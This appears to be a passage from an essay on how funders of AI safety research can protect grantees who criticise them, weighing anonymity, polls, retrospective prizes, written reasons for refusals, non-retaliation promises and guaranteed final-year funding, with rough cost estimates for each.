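It's hard to tell how much difference the gift made. Yudkowsky says he sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice. The first time was in 2001, when he told its main supporter, who had been paying for rapid progress towards AI, that making AI safe might be a problem. He kept his job both times and expected he could change course again. But he founded MIRI, and most employees couldn't count on keeping their jobs if they did something similar.

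Most researchers would also have to build up their own savings. The policy researcher who would lose $75,000 during a nine-month job search would need seven and a half years to save that much at $10,000 a year. Funders could raise salaries to speed this up, but they could then afford fewer researchers.

### Anonymity

Anonymous critics don't risk their funding or friendships unless someone identifies them. But readers can't check their expertise or conflicts of interest, and careless or malicious critics face no consequences for being wrong. Anonymity therefore works better for pointing out a mistake in a published calculation, which anyone can check, than for making an accusation that rests on the author's word.

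Pseudonymous evaluators on Lightcone Commons face the same problem. *Lightcone Commons* warns that new donors, who can't look these evaluators up, are less likely to trust them with money. People can also criticize privately by sending Coefficient Giving anonymous feedback through a form, but staff can't reply to ask what a vague complaint meant.

Anonymous polls could make it socially easier to dissent under one's own name, by showing silent dissenters that others share their views. The organisers would have to withhold results for very small groups, since a reader might recognise the only sceptic at a particular office. Polls also can't replace public argument, because the numbers don't show why people hold their views.

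### Prizes, reasons and promises

The software engineer who urged people to risk their grants also suggested prizes for critics whose warnings the community had ignored and later accepted. Unlike an essay contest, these prizes would reward people who spoke without an invitation. A researcher who expects to lose $5,000 by publishing and sees a 30% chance of winning would need a prize of about $16,700 to break even.

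Retrospective prizes suit predictions about AI timelines better than estimates of extinction risk. A sceptic about extinction by 2100 would have to wait until then for a clear result, and nobody would be left to pay someone who correctly predicted extinction. Judges would also have to allow for luck, because if 100 people each make a prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, at least one of them will probably be right.

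Written reasons for refusals could reduce unfounded fear, since an applicant who learns that the budget ran out has less reason to think they were refused because of a blog post. But writing these explanations would take a lot of work. UK AISI's project had over 800 applications and announced 60 grantees. At 20 minutes each, explaining about 740 refusals would take one person more than six weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) report shortened even its explanations of successful grants because the fund's managers had too little time.

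Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that he had come to see greater drawbacks and fewer benefits in public explanation, though he still valued it. Giving applicants reasons privately avoids some of these drawbacks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its recommenders for some positive or negative feedback on the groups they assess. But a reviewer who writes "weak strategic judgment" may mean that the group reasoned poorly or only that it reached a conclusion the reviewer dislikes, and the applicant can't tell which.

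A cheaper option is for a funder to promise publicly not to penalise disagreement. Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted critics to "feel rewarded rather than punished for speaking up". Such a promise makes retaliation more embarrassing and gives staff something to quote if a colleague wants to punish a critic. But it can't bind a donor who hasn't made it. When Luke Muehlhauser described Open Philanthropy's openness to disagreement in his quick takes (posted as lukeprog), a reader asked whether his not mentioning the donor, Good Ventures, was significant.

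Outsiders couldn't detect a small penalty for criticism, so they would have to trust a funder's promise not to impose one. The funder could strengthen the promise by guaranteeing renewal to anyone who had recently criticised it, but failing grantees would then rush to publish criticism. Funders need to be able to refuse bad work, including bad work by critics. Under a credible promise, a grantee's conclusions therefore wouldn't count against them but their reasoning might, and reviewers would still have to use their judgment in the hardest cases.

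### When the boldest critics leave

The railway Hirschman described got worse partly because its most demanding customers could switch to other transport instead of complaining. Arrangements that protect a few prominent critics could make a funder worse in the same way, if those critics leave instead of pressing it to improve.

Ten grantees might share an objection to how a funder judges timelines. The first will voice it whatever anyone else does, the second will if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If another donor starts funding the first grantee, who then loses interest in the old funder, none of the other nine will speak, but if the tenth leaves instead, the other nine still will. Real people are less predictable, but the example shows why it matters who leaves as well as how many.

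This is a bigger danger for complaints about how a funder behaves than for arguments about AI. A researcher who moves to another funder can still publish a risk estimate, and people at the old funder can read it. Yudkowsky made his accusations against Open Philanthropy years after its last grant to MIRI. A critic who leaves for an unrelated career is more likely to stop speaking publicly altogether.

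Protecting every grantee would avoid much of this problem. Funders already give exit grants and final-year funding, but only at their discretion. If every grantee who was refused renewal were guaranteed a final year of funding, the researcher in the table would have time to replace the income before it stopped. The $2.5 million that would endow one famous critic could pay for 25 such years. The guarantee would still be expensive. A funder with 100 of these researchers that refused 20% of renewals would spend $2 million a year on work it no longer wanted.
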